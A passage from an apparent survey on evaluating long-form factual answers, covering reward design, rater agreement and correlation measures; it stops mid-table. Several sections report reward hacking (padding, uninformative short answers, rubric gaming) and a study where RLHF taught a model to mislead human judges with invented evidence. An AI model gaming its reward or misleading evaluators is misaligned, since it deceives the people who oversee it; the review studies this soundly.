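Errors in measuring a feature also tend to shrink its weight. VeriScore accepts many false claims, so if its score gets a small weight, that may be partly because it measures truth poorly. The weight also depends on which pairs of answers are in the sample. If both answers in a pair are usually about equally accurate, the data contain little information about how people respond to a serious error.

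Even a perfectly measured weight would only describe what voters chose. About 70% of the sample comes from forums, where people may vote without checking anything. An error that nobody notices gets a weight of zero, but it may do the most harm. How much factual correctness should count depends on what the answer is for, and can't be determined from votes.

### One number or several

The main argument for merging the scores is that some decisions need a single ranking. A leaderboard has to put one system first, and a developer with twenty versions of a model has to release one of them. Separate scores often don't give a clear winner, because one version is more accurate and another reads better. Without an agreed formula, developers can also emphasise whichever score makes their system look good.

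The argument for separate scores is that a merged score hides trade-offs between qualities. For instance, PaLM and T5 tied on DR despite having different strengths. Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, object to single overall scores because they mix presentation with correctness. In their worked example, an AI agent had to find data for predicting which credit-card customers would default. It picked the wrong datasets and matched only about 5 of the 12 expected facts. On a scale from 0 to 9, it scored 2.1 for accuracy, 8.0 for clarity and 8.5 for tone. Its overall score of 5.1 suggests a mediocre answer and hides the gap between its low accuracy and its high clarity and tone.

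A merged score is useful for ranking and its components are useful for diagnosis, so a developer can publish both. Keeping the components separate is harder in training, because the usual methods require a single number.

### When the merged score becomes the target

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A quality that the reward leaves out can get worse during training without lowering the reward.

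Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward for long answers with three parts. F is the number of claims that VeriScore finds supported, and T is the total number of claims:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μJ

F/(T + 1) is factual precision, slightly lowered for answers with few claims. The second term rewards detail, so that the model doesn't state only a few safe facts. To keep answers relevant, J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 if not. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version without J answered that he is an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

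The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B trained with different parts of the reward, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model to the original.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
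| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Adding the detail term to precision improved both factual measures, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model padded its answers with true general statements. Adding the judge instead raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose that version as their main model, so their final reward has no detail term.

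The nominal weights are again a poor guide to the effects. With λ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, yet the model trained with that term behaved quite differently. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. No people rated the answers, so the win rates reflect only GPT-4o's judgments.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds three safeguards to a factual reward: a score from a model of human preferences to keep answers readable, a reward for correct formatting, and a penalty for excessive length.

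Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a threshold instead of a sum. An answer gets 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The score has no term for style, so a separate penalty for letting the trained model drift too far from the original has to preserve writing quality.

They compared this reward with two others on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, an LLM judge compares answers to general requests.

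| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| LLM judge's overall rating | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Training on the judge's rating alone made the answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. VeriScore reduced errors but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors slightly further and lowered the AlpacaEval score by less than a point. On biographies, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward made 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.6 against 8.8).

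Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute their success both to the all-or-nothing rule and to judging the whole answer at once. Quality still fell when they turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off of 0.5. Their own reward can also be earned by saying almost nothing, since such an answer contains no contradictions. When they weakened the drift penalty, the model exploited this by writing very short, uninformative answers.

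Checklist rewards tend to have the opposite problem, because they give credit for what an answer includes and mostly don't penalize what it should have left out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on a checklist raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

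*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small Qwen model trained on medical questions. With a checklist reward alone, the model's answers became almost four times as long and won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding two general criteria to the checklist, that everything in the answer be necessary and that everything be correct, raised the win rate to just 4.3%. Presumably the model lost little reward by ignoring them, since they were only two items in a long sum.

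Ryu and colleagues had more success when they made precision a separate score and merged it with the checklist score, which they call recall. Their precision is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, they give each checklist item one point of credit and divide it among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns little. They merge the two scores with a weighted harmonic mean:

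F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is ordinary F1, and a higher β gives recall more weight. The table compares several training rewards. (F1 is the average over individual answers, so it is lower than the F1 of the two averages.)

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 26.3 |
| Checklist only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| Arithmetic mean | 26.2 | 55.3 | 32.8 |
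| F1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 |
| F_β with β = 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
| F_β with β = 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

The choice of mean hardly affected the ATLAS rankings, but it made a clear difference in training. Training on the arithmetic mean improved the model's precision but did little for recall. The model trained on F1 scored higher even on the arithmetic mean (42.9 against 40.8), so its advantage does not depend on using F1 as the measure. An LLM judge preferred the F1-trained model's answers to the original model's in 68.0% of comparisons.

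*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes the merging rule while keeping every criterion the same. Its main experiments train Qwen3-4B on checklists for medical advice. They measure coverage, which is the score on each question's own checklist, and appropriateness, which is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. An LLM judge applies both sets of criteria.

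A weighted sum is risky because a model could raise its reward by dropping the most important recommendation and naming one more checklist item without discussing it. In an experiment before any training, naming the extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
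| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria, so that a group counts only if the answer meets all of them, recovered about a third of the loss. Giving the whole checklist one overall score did slightly better. Neither shorter answers nor different weights reversed the loss. The last row adds conditions that void a group, such as delaying urgent care. Partial credit within these groups worked about as well (36.3), so the all-or-nothing rule may matter less than not giving separate credit for each criterion. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered little, and the groups had to be rewritten.

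Training on any of the merged rewards left appropriateness well below the original model's 54.1. Even the rewritten groups are added into a total, so extra material still raised the reward, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. Training the same model to imitate example answers from the checklist collection, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered scores on two multiple-choice tests in medicine and science by about five points each.

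## What human raters respond to

Most of these training experiments used an LLM judge to decide whether the answers had improved. Researchers usually test such judges, and other automatic scores, against human ratings. But people who rate long answers often disagree with one another and overlook many errors.

### How people give ratings

Raters can score each quality separately, for example fluency from 1 to 5. Such scores are easy to average, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains a factual error, reduce this problem because they are narrower. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used both formats. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

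Raters can also choose the better of two answers. They don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means, but their choice doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether both answers are bad. Ranking lets them compare more than two answers at once. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts award gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports, with ties allowed. Each ranking counts as three pairwise judgments, so one gold and two silvers means two wins for the gold report and a tie between the other two.

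Careful rating is slow. The experts in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) took 15 to 30 minutes per question. Hwang and colleagues' experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on three reports, and about 90 minutes when they also rated each quality.

### Agreement and kappa

Inter-rater agreement is how often people who judge the same answers independently reach the same verdict. A raw percentage can mislead, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

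κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater gave as many of each verdict as they actually did, but at random.

Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 answers is acceptable, and each rejects the same number.

| Answers | Both accept | Both reject | Disagree | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
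| Half good, half bad | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Nearly all good | 89 | 1 | 10 | 90% | 89% | 0.11 |

In the second row, each rater accepts 94 answers, so they would agree on about 89 even if each picked those 94 at random. Of the 11 answers that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only one.

In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI assistants use what they remember about a person, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0.

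Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. Park and colleagues got a low Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) when people judged the quality of long answers. They concluded that the low value didn't reflect real disagreement, because nearly everyone had said "yes". *PairPref* cautions that raters who agree on the common verdict may still disagree on the exceptions. For factual errors, the cautious reading seems better, since the raters' job is to find the exceptions.

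Choices between two answers are usually less lopsided. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, that gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

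The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these choices. That makes sense if the model has to predict one expert's choice, but a model that predicts what most experts prefer could do better, because the majority view is less erratic than any one person's.

### Experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues made the first systematic study of how experts judge long answers. They hired 13 people with degrees in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. The experts made 260 comparisons between pairs of answers to 140 Reddit questions and explained each choice in a paragraph. About half the pairs contained a GPT-3 answer and a popular human answer, and the rest contained two human answers with different numbers of votes.

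On average, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one 62% of the time. GPT-3 won 90% of the comparisons in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers averaged 356 words and GPT-3's about 85. The law figure comes from one expert and ten questions, so it is weak evidence about lawyers in general.

In the four fields with more than one expert, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Many disagreements came from different priorities. For example, two physicists compared explanations of how a loudspeaker plays several frequencies at once. One explanation used colliding ocean waves as an analogy. One physicist rejected it because ocean waves and sound waves move differently, while the other preferred it because it was easy to picture.

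Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 by crowdworkers who had rated answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web. The experts mentioned factual correctness 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow.

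The two groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote much longer explanations, which gave them more room to mention everything. The gap in how often the groups mentioned facts may therefore overstate the difference in how much they cared about facts.

Xu and colleagues then tested 12 automatic metrics on these and earlier choices. The table shows how often several methods picked the same answer as the raters. QAFactEval generates questions about an answer and checks whether its replies match those found in retrieved documents. The trained model is a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 9,000 WebGPT comparisons.

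| Method | Experts' overall preference | WebGPT raters' overall preference | WebGPT raters on factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 58% | 53% | 46% |
| Pick the longer answer | 68% | 52% | 57% |
| QAFactEval | – | 50% | 69% |
| GPT-3 trained on choices | 69% | 55% | 58% |
| Another human rater | 80% | 73% | – |

No metric reliably predicted overall preference. The trained model predicted the experts' choices barely better than always picking the longer answer. QAFactEval did no better than chance on overall preference but was the best metric for factual correctness. It had an advantage there because it checks answers against documents, as the WebGPT raters did when they judged correctness.

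Coherence was also easier to predict than overall preference. Self-BLEU, which measures how much an answer's sentences resemble one another, picked the answer that raters found more coherent 59% to 64% of the time. Perplexity did so only 21% of the time when raters compared a human answer with one from Krishna and colleagues' system, presumably because the system's repetitive text was easy for a language model to predict.

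Xu and colleagues concluded that a single overall score for a long answer isn't meaningful, and recommended separate ratings by experts. That may go too far, since two experts chose the same answer 80% of the time.

### Experts on research reports

Hwang and colleagues tested these issues on long reports with citations, which AI systems now write in reply to research questions. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for questions in computer science. An LLM judge gives each report four scores, and the benchmark averages them into one:

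- **Answer recall:** how many of the expected points the report covers.
- **Answer relevance:** the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- **Citation recall:** the share of claims that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

In the first of three settings, five experts ranked reports from six systems on 200 randomly assigned questions. This produced 600 pairwise judgments, with two experts on every comparison. The experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time, and the merged score matched their judgments 51.6% of the time. When both experts agreed, the merged score matched their verdict in 62.4% of cases.

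These figures are near 50%, but chance agreement would be only 33% if the three possible verdicts (a win for either answer or a tie) were equally common. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a full disagreement when one expert chose a tie and the other chose a winner. They report that half credit for such cases would raise agreement between experts from 55.0% to 82.9%. This can't be right as described, because half credit would raise agreement to only 77.5% even if every disagreement involved a tie. Full credit could produce the published figure, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons.

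The merged score matched the experts' rankings more closely for systems than for individual reports. The correlation was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for reports, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. One system, Elicit, accounted for much of the mismatch. The benchmark ranked it second of six and the experts ranked it fifth, perhaps because Hwang and colleagues had reformatted its reports to look like the others. Without Elicit, the system-level correlation was 0.70.

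Agreement also depends heavily on which systems the experts compare. The experts agreed 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best systems, and the merged score matched them 43.4% of the time. Those rates rose to 73.1% and 83.7% when the best system was compared with the worst. A benchmark can therefore show high agreement simply because its systems differ widely in quality.

### Rating each quality separately

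In the second setting, four of the experts chose questions close to their own field. In the third, all five wrote questions about their own research and judged the answers to them. In both settings, they rated the four qualities separately and then ranked the reports. The table shows how often each of the judge's scores agreed with the experts' overall ranking and with their ratings of the same quality.

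| Judge's score | Near their field: ranking | Near their field: same quality | Own questions: ranking | Own questions: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

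The answer-recall score, which measures what a report leaves out, agrees with experts more than twice as often when they are asked about omissions as when they rank the reports overall. It measures omissions moderately well, but would look almost useless if judged only by the overall rankings. Agreement on citation precision hardly changed with separate ratings, so they don't improve agreement for every score.

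The merged score agreed with experts less often on their own questions (57.3%) than on questions near their field (65.0%). Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. That is plausible, but the two settings had only 75 and 60 pairwise judgments, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The experts also valued different things. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's depended much more on whether citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to real disagreement about what makes a good report, not to carelessness. If they're right, more careful rating won't bring agreement on overall quality close to 100%.

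### Confident wording and missed errors

Differences in taste can't explain why raters overlook false statements. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered crowdworkers' overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. They then tested whether an answer's style affects how many errors people notice.

Hosking and colleagues told language models to write either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", without showing raters these instructions. The tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues also carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group of checkers found a factual error, excluding refusals.

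| Style | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The careful check found the most errors in the assertive answers, where crowdworkers found the fewest. The check covered only about 60 answers per style, so its percentages are uncertain, but the gap for assertive answers is too large to be due to chance.

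Later experiments have mostly had similar results. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI explanation each, giving a moral judgment about a scene in a picture, and asked whether it contained an error. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording ("definitely", "without doubt"). These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

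The same experiment suggests that missing content is harder to notice than false content. People reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that skipped an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations. Human ratings may therefore be a weaker check on fact recall than on factual precision, unless raters have a list of what an answer should include.

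Longer explanations can increase people's trust in an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely an AI answer was to be correct, given its explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when they saw only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

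In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants caught wrong answers to reasoning questions 54% of the time when the explanation was of medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. However, the study used only seven wrong answers, each shown at only one length, so the mistakes in the medium-length ones may have been easier to spot.

Even people who can test an answer miss errors in it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and could run the code. They failed to spot 39% of the incorrect answers, and seven said the logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had convinced them. They still preferred the human answers 65% of the time.

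Readers can also miss a correction because of how it is worded. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers rated the accuracy of false statements that a model had disputed in its reply. The study tested indirect corrections and corrections mixed with agreement, and most of the model's ways of disputing a statement did not reliably lower the ratings. A fact-recall score can therefore credit an answer for a correct fact that the reader did not take in.

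Training a model on human approval can lead people to accept more of its wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small Llama model to win approval for its answers about long passages. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. They accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 65.1% after it, although its accuracy had barely improved. The model had learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, so confident phrasing alone does not explain the increase.

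Three minutes is short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and people might have caught more with more time, though extra time may not be enough. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent on a claim barely correlated with whether they judged it correctly. People given explanations or retrieved passages were also fairly confident in their wrong verdicts.

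### When a metric disagrees with people

When a factual metric disagrees with human raters, the metric may be wrong or the raters may have missed an error, and the rate of agreement doesn't show which. If Hosking and colleagues' own checks of the assertive answers were right, and the crowdworkers marked only real errors, a perfect fact checker would disagree with the crowdworkers on about 22% of those answers, while a program that never reported an error would disagree on only about 2%.

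Inter-rater agreement can be high even when the raters are wrong, because they may all trust the same confident sentence. Someone has to re-examine the disputed answers to find out who is right.

Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 passages on which the experts and an LLM judge had disagreed about answer relevance, along with the judge's reasons where available. The experts kept their own verdict about 16% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the judge's verdict or called the difference subjective, and they switched more often on questions outside their own research.

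This suggests that many of the disagreements were not the judge's mistakes. But the experts knew which verdict was the judge's, and a persuasive explanation can convince people even when it is wrong. A fairer test would hide the source of each verdict and give reviewers the evidence for both.

Human raters and language models sometimes disagree because they apply different standards. *LongRecall* (2025) found that when the two disagreed about whether an answer contained a required fact, people had usually accepted a match that the models rejected. The people took context into account, while the models followed the instructions strictly. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite when 15 researchers checked 80 claims against their citations. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the LLM judge had rated the claim fully supported and the researcher had not. More checking won't settle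 such cases until someone decides how much of a fact an answer must contain, or how much of a claim a citation must support.

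## Measuring agreement, and what happened to the DR score's near-perfect match

Researchers judge an automatic score mainly by how closely it follows human ratings, even though human raters miss errors and disagree with one another. In 2022, Stelmakh and colleagues reported that the DR score's correlation with raters' overall impression of the answers was 95.2, where 100 is a perfect match. In 2025, Xian and colleagues tested DR's two halves on newer answers and found correlations with human ratings of 11.4 for ROUGE-L and 23.0 for Disambig-F1. The two studies calculated agreement differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

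### Four measures of agreement

Suppose people rate four answering systems, and two metrics score the same four. The numbers are invented.

| System | People | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 34 | 10 |
| B | 42 | 32 | 40 |
| C | 44 | 30 | 58 |
| D | 90 | 60 | 60 |

Pearson's correlation (r) measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line. If xᵢ is the metric's score for system i, yᵢ is the human score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then:

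r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, 0 means no linear relation and −1 means a perfect falling line.

Spearman's correlation (ρ) ignores the size of the gaps and uses only the ranks. For n systems without ties, where dᵢ is the difference between system i's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's correlation (τ) looks at pairs of systems. It counts the pairs that the metric and people put in the same order (P) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (Q):

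τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Pairwise accuracy uses the same counts but is easier to interpret. It is P / (P + Q), the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly, so random guessing gives about 50%.

| Measure | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Spearman | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Kendall | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 100% |

Metric 1 ranks A, B and C in reverse order, but its Pearson correlation is still nearly perfect because D is far better than the rest and Metric 1 gives it a far higher score. Metric 2 gets the whole order right but gives C and D almost the same score, though people rated them very differently. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) advises reporting both Pearson and Kendall when the size of the gaps and the order both matter.

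### Whole systems or single answers

Agreement also depends on what the researcher correlates. In this invented example, three systems answer three questions, and people and a metric both score every answer from 1 to 9.

| System | Scored by | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| X | Metric | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | People | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
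| Y | Metric | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | People | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Z | Metric | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

System-level agreement compares only the systems' average scores, which match perfectly, so the correlation is 1. Answer-level agreement compares individual answers, which can be grouped in three ways. Within each question, the metric ranks the three systems correctly, for a correlation of 1. Within each system, it ranks the answers in reverse order, for a correlation of −1. Pooling all nine answers gives a correlation of 0.8. A developer could safely use this metric to choose Z over X, but not to find X's worst answer, because the metric gives X's best answer the lowest score.

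*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combined these four groupings with the three correlation coefficients and applied all 12 measures to 32 metrics, using human ratings of summaries, translations, stories and other texts. The choice of measure changed which metrics ranked higher, and the grouping mattered more than the coefficient. System-level correlations were the worst at distinguishing between two metrics and ranked the metrics least consistently across two halves of the data. Pooled Pearson correlations did best on both tests.

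System-level agreement is usually higher because averaging cancels random errors. If a metric is typically 20 points off on a single answer, in a random direction, its average over 400 answers is typically only one point off. Errors that always favour the same system don't cancel, however many questions there are.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) measured the difference on long answers from TREC 2024, an evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST. NIST assessors edited a list of facts for each of 36 questions and marked which facts each answer contained. GPT-4o wrote its own lists and marked the answers itself. The two sets of fact-recall scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.887 across systems, 0.490 within questions and 0.328 over all the answers pooled. The paper concludes that the automatic method could replace people when the goal is to rank systems, but is inadequate for debugging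 individual answers.

Much of the disagreement came from the lists. When GPT-4o used the assessors' lists and only did the marking, the correlation rose to 0.662 within questions and 0.599 over all answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which also generates such lists automatically, likewise found higher agreement on system averages than on single questions. It suggests, plausibly, that people and programs differ over which facts are central to a question, so any one list is like a sample from many valid lists, and averaging a system's scores over many questions evens out the differences. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports the same pattern for automatic judgments of whether retrieved documents are relevant.

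Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, compared the two levels for several metrics at once. Native speakers wrote questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and two annotators judged whether each model's answer was correct. The table gives results for the text-only questions. (chrF counts shared runs of letters.)

| Metric | System level | Answer level |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |
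| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.95 | 0.79 |

ROUGE-L's agreement fell far more than the judge's. The size of the drop is only approximate because the two columns use different coefficients, Spearman for systems and a form of Pearson for single answers. Most of the reference answers are short phrases, often names, which suit a word-overlap measure like ROUGE-L, so it would probably do worse on paragraphs.

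### When scores tie

Averages over hundreds of answers almost never tie, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out, but scores for single answers often do. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues examined, two translations of the same sentence received the same human score 53% of the time, mostly because neither contained errors.

The usual versions of Kendall's correlation give a metric no credit for correctly predicting such ties. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets all six tied pairs wrong. The most common version of Kendall's correlation is almost the same for both metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77. If a correctly predicted tie counts as a success, pairwise accuracy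 is 93% for the first and 60% for the second.

That rule creates a new problem, because metrics that score to many decimal places rarely produce ties. Metric-X, a trained translation metric, tied on 0.7% of the English–German pairs, while a prompted GPT-4 tied on 70%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count small differences as ties, and choose for each metric the cut-off that gives it the highest accuracy.

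A metric can raise its reported agreement by giving all the answers to a question the same score when they are hard to tell apart. The correlation for that question is then 0/0, and researchers in practice leave the question out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues did this with Metric-X by rounding its scores into a few broad bands, and its correlation rose by a large margin.

The DR score would produce many ties if applied to single answers. It is a geometric mean, so every answer from which the reading model extracts nothing correct would score zero, however well written it is.

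### Systems of similar quality

Metric 1's high Pearson correlation came entirely from one unusual system, and this happens with real data too. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) looked at 22 English–German translation systems, two of which were outliers in the human ratings. The metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings over all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers. An outlier can also hide agreement, as Elicit did in Hwang and colleagues' study of research reports.

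Developers rarely need a metric to distinguish a very good system from a very bad one. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that recent papers on news summaries reported an average improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, a version of ROUGE that counts single shared words. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1's Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.45 on one collection of summaries and 0.73 on another. For pairs no more than 0.5 points apart, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.0, so on differences of the size that researchers typically publish, ROUGE-1 agreed with human raters about as often as would be expected by chance.

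Some of that collapse may come from having too few human ratings. If two systems are nearly equal, a few hundred ratings may not be enough to show which is better, and even a perfect metric would then seem to fail. Deutsch, Dror and Roth acknowledge this and call their figures only the best estimates the data allow. Small groups of systems also give erratic results. Mathur and colleagues ranked German–English systems by human rating and found that BLEU, another word-overlap metric, correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth but at −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) likewise found that most metrics lost their agreement with people among the top few systems on some collections, while several metrics improved on another.

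One way to account for the uncertainty is soft pairwise accuracy, which *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* uses alongside ordinary pairwise accuracy. It reflects how strong the statistical evidence is for each difference between systems, in both the human ratings and the metric's scores, and not only which system scored higher.

### The 2022 human study

Stelmakh and colleagues tested DR on 45 random questions from ASQA's development set. Each question had answers from six sources, two of them human. They split each question's answers into three pairs and judged the pairs themselves, without being told where the answers came from. This gave 135 pairs in all and 45 comparisons for each source.

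For each pair, they chose the better answer for comprehensiveness, for fluency and for overall impression. A source earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and its score is the percentage of possible points it earned. They also checked how many of the specific questions a reader could answer correctly from each text.

| Answers | DR | Questions answered | Fluency | Overall impression |
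|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 from memory | 15.7 | 8.4 | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| Top JPR passage | 28.1 | 36.1 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
| T5 with one passage | 29.2 | 25.7 | 38.9 | 41.1 |
| T5 with five passages | 33.7 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| People without the list | 42.3 | 52.7 | 66.7 | 74.4 |
| People with the list | 61.8 | 94.3 | 82.2 | 88.9 |

The judging was blind, though perhaps not completely, because an unedited Wikipedia passage of about 200 words is easy to recognise next to a 65-word answer. The raters had also written the criteria for a good ASQA answer, so their idea of quality was probably closer to what DR measures than an ordinary reader's.

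The next table gives the Pearson correlations they reported between the automatic and human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Metric | Questions answered | Comprehensiveness | Fluency | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 72.4 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 81.9 |
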